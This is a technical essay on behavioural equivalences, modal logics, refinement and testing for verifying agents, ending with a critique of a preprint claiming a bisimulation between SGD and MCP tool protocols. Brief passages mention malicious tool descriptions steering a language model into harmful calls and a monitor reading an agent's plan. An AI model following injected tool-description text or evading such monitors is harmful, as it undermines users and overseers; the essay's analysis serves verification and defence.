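Hennessy–Milner logic builds formulas from "true", "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and a modality for steps. In the weak version, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ holds in a state if some weak *a* transition leads from it to a state where φ holds. The formula ⟨⟨ε⟩⟩φ is the same for hidden steps alone, including none. We also write aφ for ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩¬φ, which means that φ holds after every weak *a* transition. Two requirements on the payment agent are then

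¬⟨⟨pay⟩⟩true (the agent cannot begin with a payment)
request⟨⟨pay⟩⟩true (after any request, a payment is still possible)

Both hold for Spec = request.pay and for Agent = request.τ.pay. This had to happen, because weakly bisimilar states satisfy exactly the same formulas. The converse also holds, as De Nicola and Vaandrager, in *Three Logics for Branching Bisimulation*, recall, provided that weak transitions with a given label lead from each state to only finitely many others. So if an agent fails the check, some formula holds for one side and not the other. For Open and Internal, the agents request.(pay + cancel) and request.(τ.pay + τ.cancel), it is

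⟨⟨request⟩⟩¬⟨⟨cancel⟩⟩true

Unlike Open, Internal can accept a request and then be unable to cancel. The formula records the attacker's winning moves, with ¬ marking where the attacker switches from one process to the other.

An example from a University of Minho course shows why the converse needs the proviso. In terms of payments, one agent can pay any finite number of times, and its first payment settles how many will follow. A second agent can do the same or pay forever. The two are not bisimilar, but no formula distinguishes them, because each formula describes only a fixed number of steps and the first agent can always choose to make more payments than that.

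Looking only a fixed number of steps ahead is also a problem for specifying agents that run for a long time. Groote and de Vink describe the remedy that mCRL2 adopted, the modal mu-calculus, which adds recursion to the logic and lets formulas carry data. For an agent whose only observable actions are *request* and *pay*, the following formula, adapted from one of theirs, requires that payments never outnumber requests:

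νX(n = 0). requestX(n + 1) ∧ pay(n > 0 ∧ X(n − 1))

Here n is the number of unpaid requests, and νX means that the condition must hold again after every step, however long the run. If every modality is weak, weakly bisimilar agents still satisfy the same formulas.

### Temporal logic without "next"

Window and Shortcut were separated by the requirement that the customer can cancel immediately after every request, which weak modalities cannot express. In Window, a weak *request* transition may include the hidden step that commits the agent to paying, so request⟨⟨cancel⟩⟩true fails for both agents.

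De Nicola and Vaandrager replace the weak modality with an "until". The formula φ⟨a⟩ψ holds in a state if the system can take hidden steps and then do *a*, with φ true in every state up to the moment of *a* and ψ true straight after it. The requirement becomes

¬(true⟨request⟩¬(true⟨cancel⟩true))

which holds for Window and fails for Shortcut. With the same proviso as before, two states satisfy the same until formulas exactly when they are branching bisimilar.

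Engineers more often write requirements in a temporal logic such as CTL*, whose formulas describe paths through a system, such as "φ holds until ψ does", "φ eventually holds" or "φ holds in the next state". CTL* needs labels on states, but a transition system has them on transitions. De Nicola and Vaandrager convert a transition system by placing a new state in the middle of every observable transition and labelling that state with the action. They prove that two finite systems are branching bisimilar exactly when their converted versions satisfy the same CTL* formulas without "next".

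For example, "no payment happens until a request has happened" carries over from Spec to Agent. But "the agent pays in the very next step after a request" does not, because Spec satisfies it while Agent plans before paying. An equivalence that ignores hidden steps cannot preserve "next", and van Glabbeek, Luttik and Trčka note in *Computation Tree Logic with Deadlock Detection* that high-level specifications often exclude it for this reason.

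Whether a requirement containing "eventually" holds depends on which paths count. De Nicola and Vaandrager's theorem for ordinary branching bisimilarity lets a path stop anywhere, so "every path eventually reaches a payment" is false even for pay.0. The standard reading counts only paths that continue for as long as they can. The requirement then holds for pay.0 but fails for Ponder, which may plan forever, and the matching equivalence has to take divergence into account. Even on this reading, the logic cannot distinguish a deadlock from an endless hidden loop. Van Glabbeek and colleagues extend the logic to distinguish them, and the resulting equivalence is divergence-preserving branching bisimilarity.

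### From the model to the running agent

These theorems are about transition systems. To conclude anything about a running agent, an engineer needs four further conditions.

The model must match the agent. In the mid-1990s, Groote and de Vink's group wrote a 169-page formal model of the KidCom, a handheld device with a touch screen and infrared communication, while Philips was developing the software. They used the model to test the infrared software, and the tests revealed deadlocks in the model. The group had assumed that a formal model was correct by definition. Groote and de Vink now think that correctness comes from comparing separate descriptions of the same thing. If a payment agent's program repeats a payment after a network error and the model leaves that branch out, the model would pass the check even though the agent could pay twice.

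The labels must record everything the requirement mentions. If the only label is *pay*, an agent that sends a hundred times the requested sum to a stranger has the same transition system as one that pays correctly. Adding the customer c and the amount m to the labels gives the specification request(c, m).pay(c, m), which excludes both errors but still allows a payment in the wrong currency. To check that the labels are complete, one can go through the requirement word by word and identify the label that records each thing it mentions.

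Hidden steps must not affect the environment in ways the model leaves out, such as through timing. If a supervisor cancels any request that goes unanswered for thirty seconds, an agent that plans for forty steps before paying may be too late, although its specification pays at once. *Branching Bisimilarity for Processes with Time-outs* (2024) and *Concrete Branching Bisimilarity for Processes with Time-outs* (2024) have to add modalities to Hennessy–Milner logic to handle time-outs. One of these modalities refers to a set X of actions that the environment currently allows. It expresses that the system can take no hidden step and no action in X, and that a time-out then leads to a state with a given property. The formulas must mention X because the environment may change while the system is idle.

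Hidden steps can also affect other components through shared memory. If the agent drafts a payment in a file during planning and an accounting agent acts on the draft, then writing the file is an interaction, and the modeller should not have hidden it. The same is true of reasoning that another component reads. Suppose a monitor stops the agent when its written plan looks suspicious. The monitor is reacting to steps that the model shows as τ, and once the engineer replaces the agent with its specification, the monitor has no plan to read. In all these cases, the modeller can fix the problem by making the steps observable or by modelling the clock, the file or the monitor as a component.

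The surroundings must also use only operators that preserve the equivalence, and Milner's choice and priority do not. *Compositional Equivalences Based on Open pNets* (Ameur-Boulifa, Henrio and Madelaine, 2020) gives a condition much like Crouzen and Lang's for systems with holes to be filled later: the system around a hole can neither synchronise on a component's hidden steps nor prevent them. A limit on internal steps violates this condition. For example, a runtime that stops every agent after ten hidden steps lets request.pay finish but cuts off an agent that plans for forty. This violation is easy to overlook because a step limit looks like a setting rather than part of the system.

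### Why equality is often the wrong demand

An engineer may have met all four conditions and still be unable to use an equivalence, because the specification permits more than the agent does. Equivalence requires the agent to be able to do everything the specification permits. If the specification is Internal, the agent may decide after a request whether to pay or cancel. An agent that always pays does nothing the specification forbids, but it isn't equivalent to Internal because it never cancels.

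Groote and de Vink originally planned for μCRL to be used to prove implementations bisimilar to their specifications. This was cumbersome because it is generally hard to write a specification that behaves exactly like an implementation, and using looser relations did not really solve the problem.

Their main example is the sliding window protocol from Tanenbaum's textbook. It delivers data in bursts whose form depends on the pattern of lost messages, so its external behaviour was very hard to describe. After a repair, the protocol behaves as a queue with room for twice the window size, which makes the specification short. The proof still took much longer than planned, and the final result appeared 14 years after they had started. Existing proof methods had trouble with messages that might be lost any number of times before delivery, and later with sequence numbers that start again from zero.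 The group eventually proved a version with unlimited sequence numbers correct, then showed that the real protocol was equal to it.

In those years, it was often most fruitful to work without a specification. Researchers generated the state space, hid most of the actions, reduced the result by a weak equivalence, and looked at what was left, which with luck was small enough to understand. Later they turned to checking separate properties in the mu-calculus, and such properties are now an indispensable part of mCRL2.

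A property need not describe the whole behaviour of a system. De Nicola and Vaandrager count this as an advantage of logics over equivalences, but it is also a weakness. An agent can satisfy the properties that it never pays before a request and always pays after one, and still close the customer's account if no property forbids that. An equivalence check would catch the closure as long as it is an observable action. Formulas for real systems also regularly run to hundreds of lines, with a dozen or so parameters, although Groote and de Vink had expected short ones.

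### Trace inclusion, weak simulation and failures refinement

Refinement still uses a complete specification but does not require the agent to be equivalent to it. The agent may do only what the specification permits, but it need not do all of it. Three common versions of refinement differ in what they compare.

- Trace inclusion requires every observable trace of the agent to be a trace of the specification.
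- Weak simulation requires a relation in which the specification matches each step of the agent with a weak transition, as in weak bisimulation, but the agent need not match the steps of the specification.
- Failures refinement compares traces together with refusals. A failure is a pair (w, X) such that, after the trace w, the process may be in a state with no hidden step and no action from the set X. Every trace and every failure of the agent must also belong to the specification.

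The table compares five agents with the specification Internal = request.(τ.pay + τ.cancel).

| Agent | What it does | Trace inclusion | Weak simulation | Failures refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| request.τ.pay | Plans, then pays. | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| request.(pay + cancel) | Lets the customer choose. | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| pay + request.pay | May pay without a request. | Fails | Fails | Fails |
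| request.0 | Accepts a request and then stops. | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 0 | Never does anything. | Passes | Passes | Fails |

All three relations exclude the forbidden payment, because *pay* alone is not a trace of Internal. Only failures refinement also excludes request.0, the agent that does nothing after a request. That agent refuses both to pay and to cancel, while Internal may refuse either one but never both. An agent that cancels every request would pass, since Internal permits it. An engineer who wants customers to be paid must use request.pay as the specification.

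Failures refinement alone does not rule out divergence. The agent request.Loop accepts a request and then plans forever, so after the request it never reaches a state without hidden steps and has no refusals. The engineer has to exclude divergence separately or use the CSP model that records it. Groote and de Vink note that CSP, unlike almost all other specification languages, has no separate language for properties. Its users write a property as a process and check it with a refinement relation based on failures.

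Trace inclusion and weak simulation can also disagree. If the specification is Committed (request.pay + request.cancel), Open passes trace inclusion and failures refinement but fails weak simulation, because after the request Open can still do either action and Committed can do only one. No customer would object to the extra choice, so weak simulation is too strict here. However, a program can check weak simulation state by state, whereas comparing traces may take exponential time, and any agent that passes weak simulation also passes trace inclusion.

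*Bisimilarity and Simulatability of Processes Parameterized by Join Interactions* (Grabmayer and Murgia, 2025) characterises simulation using formulas without negation. The same idea explains the results in the weak simulation column. If a formula with weak modalities and no negation holds for the agent, it also holds for the specification. The agent therefore cannot do anything the specification cannot do, so prohibitions carry over to the agent. A requirement that something remain possible, such as request⟨⟨pay⟩⟩true, does not carry over, because request contains negations.

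### Equivalence in a restricted environment

A specification may also be hard to write because it covers situations that never arise. Larsen, in *Context-Dependent Bisimulation between Processes*, proposed comparing processes relative to information about their context. Grabmayer and Murgia restate his definition. It uses a separate relation Bₑ for each state e of the environment. If p Bₑ q and the environment can do *a* and move to e′, then

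1. if p –a→ p′, there is a q′ with q –a→ q′ and p′ Bₑ′ q′;
2. if q –a→ q′, there is a p′ with p –a→ p′ and p′ Bₑ′ q′.

Nothing has to match an action that the environment cannot take part in. For example, let

Clerk = request.(pay + cancel.Refund)

where Refund is a long procedure with a thousand states. For a customer who only ever makes a request and accepts the payment, Clerk is equivalent to request.pay, and the proof needs three pairs: one before the request, one after it, and one after the payment. The engineer does not have to specify Refund or even model it.

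Larsen and Milner apply this idea to a protocol in *A Compositional Protocol Verification Using Relativized Bisimulation*. They consider it essential, in any part-by-part proof, to be able to ignore behaviour of a part that is irrelevant in the complete system. In a report version, *A Complete Protocol Verification using Relativized Bisimulation*, they add that it may be difficult to prove anything suitable about one part without the constraint that the other parts impose. The interface constraint that cut the task list from 101 states to 2 served a similar purpose.

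An equivalence proved for one environment also holds for some others. Larsen's main theorem applies to environments in which each action leads from a state to only finitely many others, and to a class of processes closed under prefix and finite choice. Under these conditions, environment f can simulate environment e exactly when every two processes that are equivalent in f are also equivalent in e. An engineer can therefore verify the agent once, for the most permissive customer expected, and the result holds for every customer whom that customer can simulate. If the verified customer never cancels, the result does not cover one who does. The engineer must then enforce the assumption that customers never cancel, perhaps by removing the cancel button.

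One might think it simpler to join each process to the environment and compare the two complete systems. Grabmayer and Murgia show that this gives the same answer for deterministic environments but may equate more processes in others. Suppose a customer may lose interest after making a request:

Customer = request.pay + request.0

The agents request.pay and request.pay + request.0 then give equivalent complete systems, since either system may stop after the request. But the second agent sometimes stops while the customer is still waiting. Larsen's definition distinguishes the agents because it compares them with the customer in the same state. Grabmayer and Murgia suggest the weaker comparison for cases where a scientist has data only from completed interactions and cannot control the environment step by step.

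### Verifying the decision itself

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, take almost the opposite approach. They argue that the most crucial thing to verify about an autonomous system is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. This changes the requirement from

□¬bad to □B¬bad

where □ means "at all future moments" and B means "the agent believes". Similarly, the requirement that something good eventually happens becomes the requirement that the agent eventually believes it has happened.

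The agents have explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, which a verification tool can inspect. The first step is to work out from an agent's program what information could reach it from outside. A model checker then explores the agent's decisions for every possible combination of that information, without a model of how the world behaves. Where possible, the checker runs on the program itself, which is slower than checking a model of the program but avoids the risk that the model is wrong. Engineers can then add assumptions about the world as separate logical statements and derive what follows for the whole system.

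Dennis and colleagues have two main aims. One is to keep the existing division between a component that makes decisions and a control system that carries them out, so that engineers can verify each separately. The other is to make assumptions about the real world explicit, because they are hidden from users in a model of the whole system. Another motivation is that people want to know whether an agent that replaces a pilot or an operator would decide as a human would with the same information. After an accident, investigators need to know what information the agent had and what it was trying to achieve.

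Observable equivalence cannot establish why an agent acts as it does. Suppose one agent pays an invoice because it has checked the order, and another pays because the invoice contains the words "approved for payment". If the model includes only genuine invoices, both agents are represented as request.τ.pay, and no equivalence based on this model can distinguish them. Adding forged invoices as a separate kind of request would reveal the second agent's fault, but someone has to think of forgery first. Checking the agent's reasons could reveal the fault even if nobody had thought of forgery.

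Verifying beliefs has the opposite weakness. An agent that sends money to the wrong account still satisfies □B¬bad if it believes the account is right. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its external effects. Comparing observable actions would catch this payment if the labels recorded the account. Belief verification also requires a program that stores its beliefs explicitly. A language model does not, so engineers cannot directly apply the method to an agent whose decisions come from one.

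In process theory, an engineer can leave an internal decision visible if it matters to them. If *check_order* is an action of the program, the specification can be request.check_order.pay, and an agent that pays without the check fails. The specification then fixes part of how the agent works, so a better agent that verifies orders another way would also fail.

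## Equivalence proofs for language-model agents

A language model is hard to write as a transition system, but the protocol through which it calls tools is much easier. In *Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols*, Schlapbach (2026) models two such protocols as processes and claims to prove them strongly bisimilar. The proof fails under the preprint's own definitions. Using weak bisimilarity instead fixes one of the errors, but the rest come from omissions in the rules and labels.

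### Two protocols and a mapping

Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD) is a research framework for assistants that carry out tasks in conversation. The assistant reads a description of each service at runtime, so it can use services that were not in its training data. Each description lists intents, such as booking a flight, and slots, which are the details an intent needs, such as the departure airport. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic, is an industry standard for connecting language-model applications to outside servers. A server can offer tools, which are functions the model may call, as well as read-only resources and reusable prompts.

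In Schlapbach's model, an intent is a term Intent(n, d, R, O, t) with a name n, a description d, required slots R and optional slots O. The flag t is true if the intent is a transaction that needs the user's approval. A tool is a term Tool(n, d, schema), where the schema describes the tool's parameters. In the main rules below, p stands for the parameters of a particular call.

| Stage | SGD | MCP |
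|---|---|---|
| Call | Intent –invoke(n, p)→ Execute(n, p) if p fills every slot in R. Otherwise Intent –invoke(n, p)→ Error(MissingSlots). | Tool –call(n, p)→ Validate(p, schema) |
| Validation | No separate step | Validate –τ→ Execute(n, p) if p conforms to the schema. Otherwise Validate –τ→ Error(ValidationError). |
| Execution | Execute(n, p) –execute→ Result(output) | Execute(n, p) –execute→ Result(output) |

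A mapping Φ translates SGD into MCP. It turns an intent into a tool with the same name and description. The tool's schema marks the slots in R as required and gives each slot's type and any fixed list of permitted values. Φ also turns Execute(n, p) into ToolCall(n, p) and leaves results and errors unchanged.

The two protocols use different labels, so the preprint matches *invoke* with *call*, and *collect*, the SGD action that fills a slot, with τ. The main theorem is that S ~ Φ(S) for every SGD process S, where ~ is strong bisimilarity, which requires each step of either process to be matched by a single step of the other.

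### The validation step

The attacker wins the strong bisimulation game on any intent and its tool in two rounds.

1. The attacker does *invoke* with the intent, which becomes Execute or Error. The tool can only answer with *call*, which takes it to Validate.
2. The attacker takes the tool's validation step. The defender would have to answer with *collect*, which neither Execute nor Error can do.

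Schlapbach's proof matches the single *invoke* with *call* and τ together, a weak transition that the preprint's definition does not allow. Weak bisimilarity does allow it, and under that relation the pair behaves like request.pay and request.τ.pay. The parameters of the call already determine whether they conform to the schema, so the validation step makes no choice and does not break branching bisimilarity either.

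### What weak bisimilarity leaves broken

Φ translates SGD's Execute into ToolCall, but the preprint gives no transition rule for ToolCall. ToolCall therefore cannot take any step, hidden or visible, to match Execute's *execute* action. The lemma that should cover this case instead compares SGD's Execute with MCP's Execute, which has a transition rule but is missing from the MCP grammar. The simplest repair is to add Execute to that grammar and have Φ translate SGD's Execute into MCP's.

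A more interesting failure concerns slot values. In one of the preprint's examples, the intent BookFlight has an origin slot that permits only ZRH, JFK and LHR. The rule for an intent checks only that the slot has a value, so a call with CDG, the code for a Paris airport, goes on to Execute. The tool's schema lists the permitted values, so validation of the same call should end in an error. Only one side can therefore execute the booking, a difference that even a comparison of traces would reveal.

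Schlapbach argues that validation succeeds exactly when all the required slots have values. That would be true if "conforms" ignored types and lists of permitted values, but the preprint doesn't define the word, and there would be little point in listing permitted values in a schema if nobody enforced them. The mismatch would matter to someone who moved a real service from one protocol to the other, but an engineer can fix it by having both sides check the same things.

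When a required slot is empty, the intent ends in Error(MissingSlots) and the tool in Error(ValidationError). Schlapbach calls these observationally equivalent, which is true only because neither can take a further step. The preprint lists *result* and *error* among its labels, but no rule produces them, so a confirmed booking, a message that the flight is full and an error are all equivalent to 0. If an engineer added the obvious rules for reporting results and errors, the two errors would no longer be equivalent, because the preprint matches error labels only when their types and messages agree. Φ would then have to translate the error types as well.

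The proof also covers parallel composition, but the MCP rules do not let processes composed in parallel take a step. Neither protocol has a rule for synchronizing two processes, so the rules as given cannot describe an agent calling a tool. The preprint builds on the π-calculus, Milner's extension of CCS in which processes can pass channels to each other. The standard π-calculus rules would fill both gaps.

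With these repairs, a short relation is enough to prove the core of the claim. It pairs Intent with Tool. For a call that passes validation, it also pairs Execute with Validate, Execute with Execute, and Result with Result. For a call that fails, it pairs Error with Validate and Error with Error. This is the relation that worked for the payment agent, with an added branch for errors.

### User approval is not a label

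SGD in fact has two rules for execution. When t is true, the rule has an extra premise, *require_approval*, and when t is false it does not. Both rules produce the same step:

Execute(n, p) –execute→ Result(output)

A premise decides whether a step exists, but bisimilarity compares only the steps and their labels. Two intents that differ only in whether they need approval are therefore strongly bisimilar, and no equivalence in the preprint can establish that a user approved anything. (The term Execute does not carry t either, so the rules as written cannot determine which of them applies.)

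The preprint's motivating example for formal semantics is a banking agent, and the question is whether a transfer can execute without prior approval. The main theorem could not answer that question even if its proof were correct, because it fails one of the four conditions for drawing conclusions about a running agent: the labels must record everything the requirement mentions.

Schlapbach does find that the approval flag gets lost, but by a different argument. Φ discards t, so translating an intent into a tool and back gives an intent whose flag is undefined. One of his examples is a tool called *delete_user*, which permanently deletes an account. He calls the flag critical for safety and warns that one cannot reliably infer it from the tool's description. This result applies only to his formal Tool term, which has fields for just a name, a description and a schema. The real protocol may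 record approval elsewhere.

If approval were an action, the equivalence check itself would have found the loss. Using *invoke* for both kinds of call, and considering only calls that pass validation, the two sides would be

Intent = invoke.approve.execute
Tool = invoke.τ.execute

Only the tool can execute without approval, so the two have different traces.

The preprint then proposes an extended protocol, MCP+, in which a tool carries metadata about its side effects and whether it requires approval. One of its encodings makes approval an explicit action between the call and the execution, which is the right kind of fix. But the SGD rules still have no such action, so the claimed bisimulation between SGD and MCP+ also fails at the approval step.

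The claimed one-to-one translation between the two also fails. A tool whose side effect is *delete* becomes an intent with t true, and every intent with t true becomes a tool whose side effect is *write*. Translating *delete_user* to an intent and back would therefore change its side effect from *delete* to *write*.

### Silent slot collection and choice

The preprint's grammar has no choice operator, so the usual counterexample to weak bisimilarity being a congruence cannot arise in it. Its examples need choice, however. In the encoding of a robust tool, which reports either success or one of several errors, the preprint joins these alternatives with the symbol that its grammar reserves for parallel composition. Read literally, the encoding would allow the tool to report success and then an error as well. A guarded sum would express the choice that was apparently intended, and guarded sums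 preserve weak bisimilarity.

Suppose an engineer adds Milner's choice operator, +, to offer the user a cancel button. If the repairs are in place, replacing an intent with its tool satisfies the root condition, because both begin with a visible call.

Slot collection is less safe. The SGD term CollectSlot(s, v).S fills slot s with the value v and continues as S, and the preprint classifies this step as silent. Φ has no clause for it. The simplest one to add would skip the collection and translate only S, which weak bisimilarity permits. But compare

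CollectSlot(origin, ZRH).BookFlight + cancel
Φ(BookFlight) + cancel

In the first process, filling in the origin is a hidden first step, so the user can lose the option to cancel before anyone has called anything. This can't happen in the other process, so the root condition rejects the replacement. Adding a τ in front of the translated tool would make the two interchangeable again, but the user could still lose the option to cancel. To keep that option, the designer has to use external choice or collect the slots after the call.

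Slot collection is also probably not always hidden. If the assistant asks the user where the flight should start, the user takes part in the step, so the step is observable. It is hidden if the assistant reads the origin from a saved profile. The model needs different labels for these two cases.

Schlapbach describes the proofs as pen-and-paper arguments and lists machine-checked versions as future work, partly because they would expose remaining gaps. A proof assistant would find many of the errors above. For example, it would flag the missing clause for CollectSlot and reject the validation rule, which produces Execute(n, p) from a term that does not contain the name n. Once Execute carried the flag, it would accept the approval rules even though they leave out a label, because that omission is a modelling flaw rather than a logical error.

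Even a correct equivalence between protocols would establish little about the language model that uses them. A language model reads tool descriptions to decide which tool to call, so a malicious description can lead it to make a harmful call that is well typed. The preprint argues that such a description cannot inject instructions into an agent if the type system treats descriptions as inert text, which the agent may display but not execute. However, the harm begins when the model reads the description, and this type system does not describe that hidden step.

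### Other formal accounts of agents

Machine-checked proofs exist for a different formal model of language-model agents. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) describes an agent as a function from text to text, in a typed lambda calculus with memory, loops with a step limit, and calls to language models and tools. In its main loop, which many agents use, the language model generates reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and starts again. Liu reports 42 theorems checked in the proof assistant Coq. The theorems include that well-typed agents fail only in defined ways, and that a loop with a step limit ends if every call to a model or tool ends. The step limit rules out divergence in the same way as a planning budget.

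The written theorem is the more specific claim that a loop with limit n unfolds at most n times, whatever its body is. Its proof assumes that the body calls the loop again at most once per round. This is true of the usual agent loop, but the typing rules also allow a body that calls the loop twice. With a limit of 20, such an agent can unfold 2²⁰ − 1 times, which is more than a million. Liu uses the theorem to show that 20 steps cost at most 20 cents at one cent per model call, but this bound needs the same assumption.

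λ_A also has a notion of equivalence, which Liu uses to simplify chains of agents. Two agents are equivalent if they return the same output for every input. This hides far more than weak bisimilarity does. Tools in λ_A are functions, so an agent that calls a payment tool, ignores the answer and returns "done" is equivalent to one that just returns "done". An engineer can use this equivalence to rearrange steps that only process text, but not to verify what an agent does to the world.

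Liu also tested a tool that looks for errors in agents' configuration files, using 835 configurations from GitHub. The tool flagged 94.1% of them as structurally incomplete, but its precision was an estimated 54% when it checked only the configuration files. Many agents keep part of their behaviour in Python code, and checking that code as well raised precision to 96–100% on smaller samples. A transition system built from a configuration file alone would probably miss behaviour for the same reason.

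In *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, Wang (2026) stays closer to process algebra. He separates an intelligence phase, in which a user and a language model produce a workflow, from an execution phase, which runs it. For the execution phase, he proves that step bisimilarity is a congruence for a language that includes +. A step is a set of actions that happen together.

This doesn't contradict the failure of weak bisimilarity under choice. Wang's rules for these processes don't treat hidden steps specially, and each step has to match a step with the same content, as in strong bisimilarity. To hide part of a workflow, one would need definitions like those in *Structural Operational Semantics for True Concurrency* (2026), which adds τ to processes of this kind and defines a branching version of step bisimilarity and a rooted one. The division into phases also suits some agents less well,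 such as those that consult their model again after every tool result, because they keep computing while they execute.

Areces, Fervari and Mondejar (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Plan-Dependent Model Equivalence*, study planning agents, not language models. Their equivalence comes from a logic of knowing how and ignores more than hidden steps. In this logic, an agent knows how to get an open invoice paid if it has a set of plans, which it may be unable to tell apart, and each plan always runs to completion and leaves the invoice paid when started from any state in which the invoice is open.

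Two systems are equivalent if each agent's plans in one have counterparts in the other that achieve corresponding results. The counterparts may differ in length, actions and intermediate states. An agent that asks a manager before paying can therefore be equivalent to one that pays straight away, unless the final state records that the manager agreed. This equivalence is suitable for checking what an agent can achieve, but not how it does so. It is also harder to compute than weak bisimilarity. Areces and colleagues prove that checking it is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm exists only if P = NP.

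### Contracts for agents and their neighbours

Some recent work on language-model agents uses contracts instead of equivalences. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the environment and G is what the agent guarantees as long as A holds. Like refinement, a contract does not require the agent to do everything it is permitted to do.

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write contracts over the sequence of an agent's tool calls. They leave out the agent's reasoning because, they argue, it affects the outside world only through those calls. A contract might require approval before any refund and limit its amount. The checker can then observe approval, which it could not do with the SGD rules.

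Their system, ContrAgent, compiles each contract into a finite automaton, which can evaluate recorded runs or block a call before it executes. It blocks any call that would leave the run no way to satisfy the contract, so a refund without approval never goes through. But it cannot make the agent act. If a contract requires a refund after every approved request, a missing refund counts as a failure only when the session ends.

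Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent is competitive with language-model judges and other safeguards on four benchmarks, and that it decides much faster on each call. They describe the work as a first step toward composing and refining contracts for agents.

In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) study the composition of components written by a language model. In their example, a language model writes the controller for a warehouse robot that must stay 0.40 metres away from a worker. The robot's perception system reports the worker's position accurately only while the robot turns slowly. A controller can follow its instructions perfectly and still make the reported position wrong by turning too fast. Tests that replace the perception system with an ideal stand-in will miss this error, because the stand-in is accurate at any turning speed.

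Their remedy is to compute the controller's requirement from the contracts around it. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Let (A₁, G₁) be the contract for the whole system and (A₂, G₂) the contract for the components that already exist, and let each guarantee include every behaviour that breaks its own assumption. The missing component then gets the contract

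(A₁ ∩ G₂, (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ G₂))

The quotient is the contract for a missing component, given the system's contract and the contract of the component's neighbours. The component may assume that the system's environment behaves as agreed and that its neighbours meet their guarantees. It must ensure the system's guarantee and satisfy its neighbours' assumptions. The quotient is the least demanding contract that works. A component's contract refines the quotient exactly when combining it with the neighbours' contract gives a contract that refines the system's.

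Suppose a system with a payment agent must never pay an invoice twice, and the bank's service guarantees this if nobody resubmits an invoice before the service has responded. The instruction "pay every approved invoice" omits that condition, and an agent that retries when a response is slow would violate it. The quotient requires the agent to wait for a response before resubmitting, as long as the service's guarantee holds.

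The quotient can only include assumptions that someone has written down. These contracts describe sets of complete behaviours, much as traces do. A requirement that the customer can still cancel after a request therefore needs either a comparison of states or an explicit action that shows which options remain.

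## Agents that can only be tested from outside

Every equivalence check described so far starts from a transition system of the agent. A company that buys an agent usually doesn't have one, and nobody can extract one from a language model's weights. The buyer can still send the agent requests and watch what it does. How much the buyer can conclude from this depends on what they can do to the agent and what they are prepared to assume about it.

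### Tests as processes

De Nicola and Hennessy (1984), in *Testing Equivalences for Processes*, model the tester as an observer, a CCS process with one extra action, ω, which reports success. The observer runs in parallel with the agent, and the two can only synchronize with each other or take hidden steps of their own. A run continues until no such step is possible, or forever. It succeeds if it reaches a state in which the observer can do ω, and fails if it deadlocks or continues forever without reaching one. An agent *may* pass a test if some run succeeds, and *must* pass it if every run succeeds.

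Two agents are testing equivalent if they may pass the same tests and must pass the same tests. For example, the customer who wants a payment can be written as the observer !request.!pay.ω. Open, which is request.(pay + cancel), must pass this test, while Committed, which is request.pay + request.cancel, may pass it but need not, so the two agents are not testing equivalent. According to *Process Behaviour* (2010), the "may" half of the definition underlies the theory of traces, and the "must" half can justify the failures models of CSP.

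Weak bisimilarity distinguishes some agents that are testing equivalent. Internal, defined as request.(τ.pay + τ.cancel), decides whether to pay or cancel just after accepting the request, while Committed decides as it accepts the request. No customer can tell the two apart, so they are testing equivalent. They are not weakly bisimilar, because only Internal can be in a state after the request where both outcomes are still possible.

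Conversely, two weakly bisimilar agents may not be testing equivalent if one of them can diverge. Ponder, the agent that can pay or go on planning at every moment, is weakly bisimilar to pay.0. But pay.0 must pass the test !pay.ω, and Ponder might not pass it, because it may plan forever. If neither agent can diverge, weak bisimilarity implies testing equivalence.

Parallel composition preserves testing equivalence because testing P ∥ R with an observer o amounts to testing P with the observer R ∥ o. If a test distinguished P ∥ R from Q ∥ R, some test would therefore also distinguish P from Q. Choice does not preserve testing equivalence, for the same reason that it does not preserve weak bisimilarity. De Nicola and Hennessy fix this by requiring two processes to remain equivalent when each is combined by choice with the same third process, whichever it is.

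A real tester sees one run at a time. One successful run proves that the agent may pass, but no number of successful runs proves that it must. A single deadlock disproves that it must pass. Testers cannot distinguish an endless run from a slow one, so they use a timeout and sometimes fail an agent that was only slow. If an agent fails one run in a thousand at random, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Repeated runs can therefore estimate the behavioural distance between an agent and its specification, but they cannot establish exact equivalence.

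### Powers that would reveal more

What would a tester have to be able to do to see every difference that bisimilarity sees? Van Glabbeek (1990), in *The Linear Time*, studies this for processes without hidden steps. He imagines the process as a black box with a display that shows the current action, switches that block actions, and lamps that show which actions are possible. Adding equipment to the box lets the observer separate more processes. Three agents show what is at stake:

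Early = request.confirm.pay + request.confirm.cancel
Late = request.(confirm.pay + confirm.cancel)
Either = request.(confirm.pay + confirm.cancel) + request.confirm.pay

The agent Early settles the outcome at the request, and Late settles it at the confirmation. A third agent, Either, usually behaves like Late, but some of its requests already guarantee a payment. No two of these agents are bisimilar, but all three are testing equivalent.

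A tester who can copy an agent mid-run can tell Early from Late. The tester makes a request, copies the agent, and confirms with each copy. One copy of Late may pay while another cancels, but all copies of Early do the same thing because Early chose between paying and cancelling when it received the request. Returning to a saved state serves the same purpose as copying, and van Glabbeek models it as an undo button.

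A tester cannot tell Late from Either by copying the agent. Only Either has requests after which *every* confirmation leads to a payment. If a hundred copies all pay, the tester may have found such a request, or Late may have happened to choose payment a hundred times. To be certain, the tester has to know that the copies have shown every possible outcome. Milner imagined that the weather determines an agent's choices and that the tester can repeat an experiment in every kind of weather.

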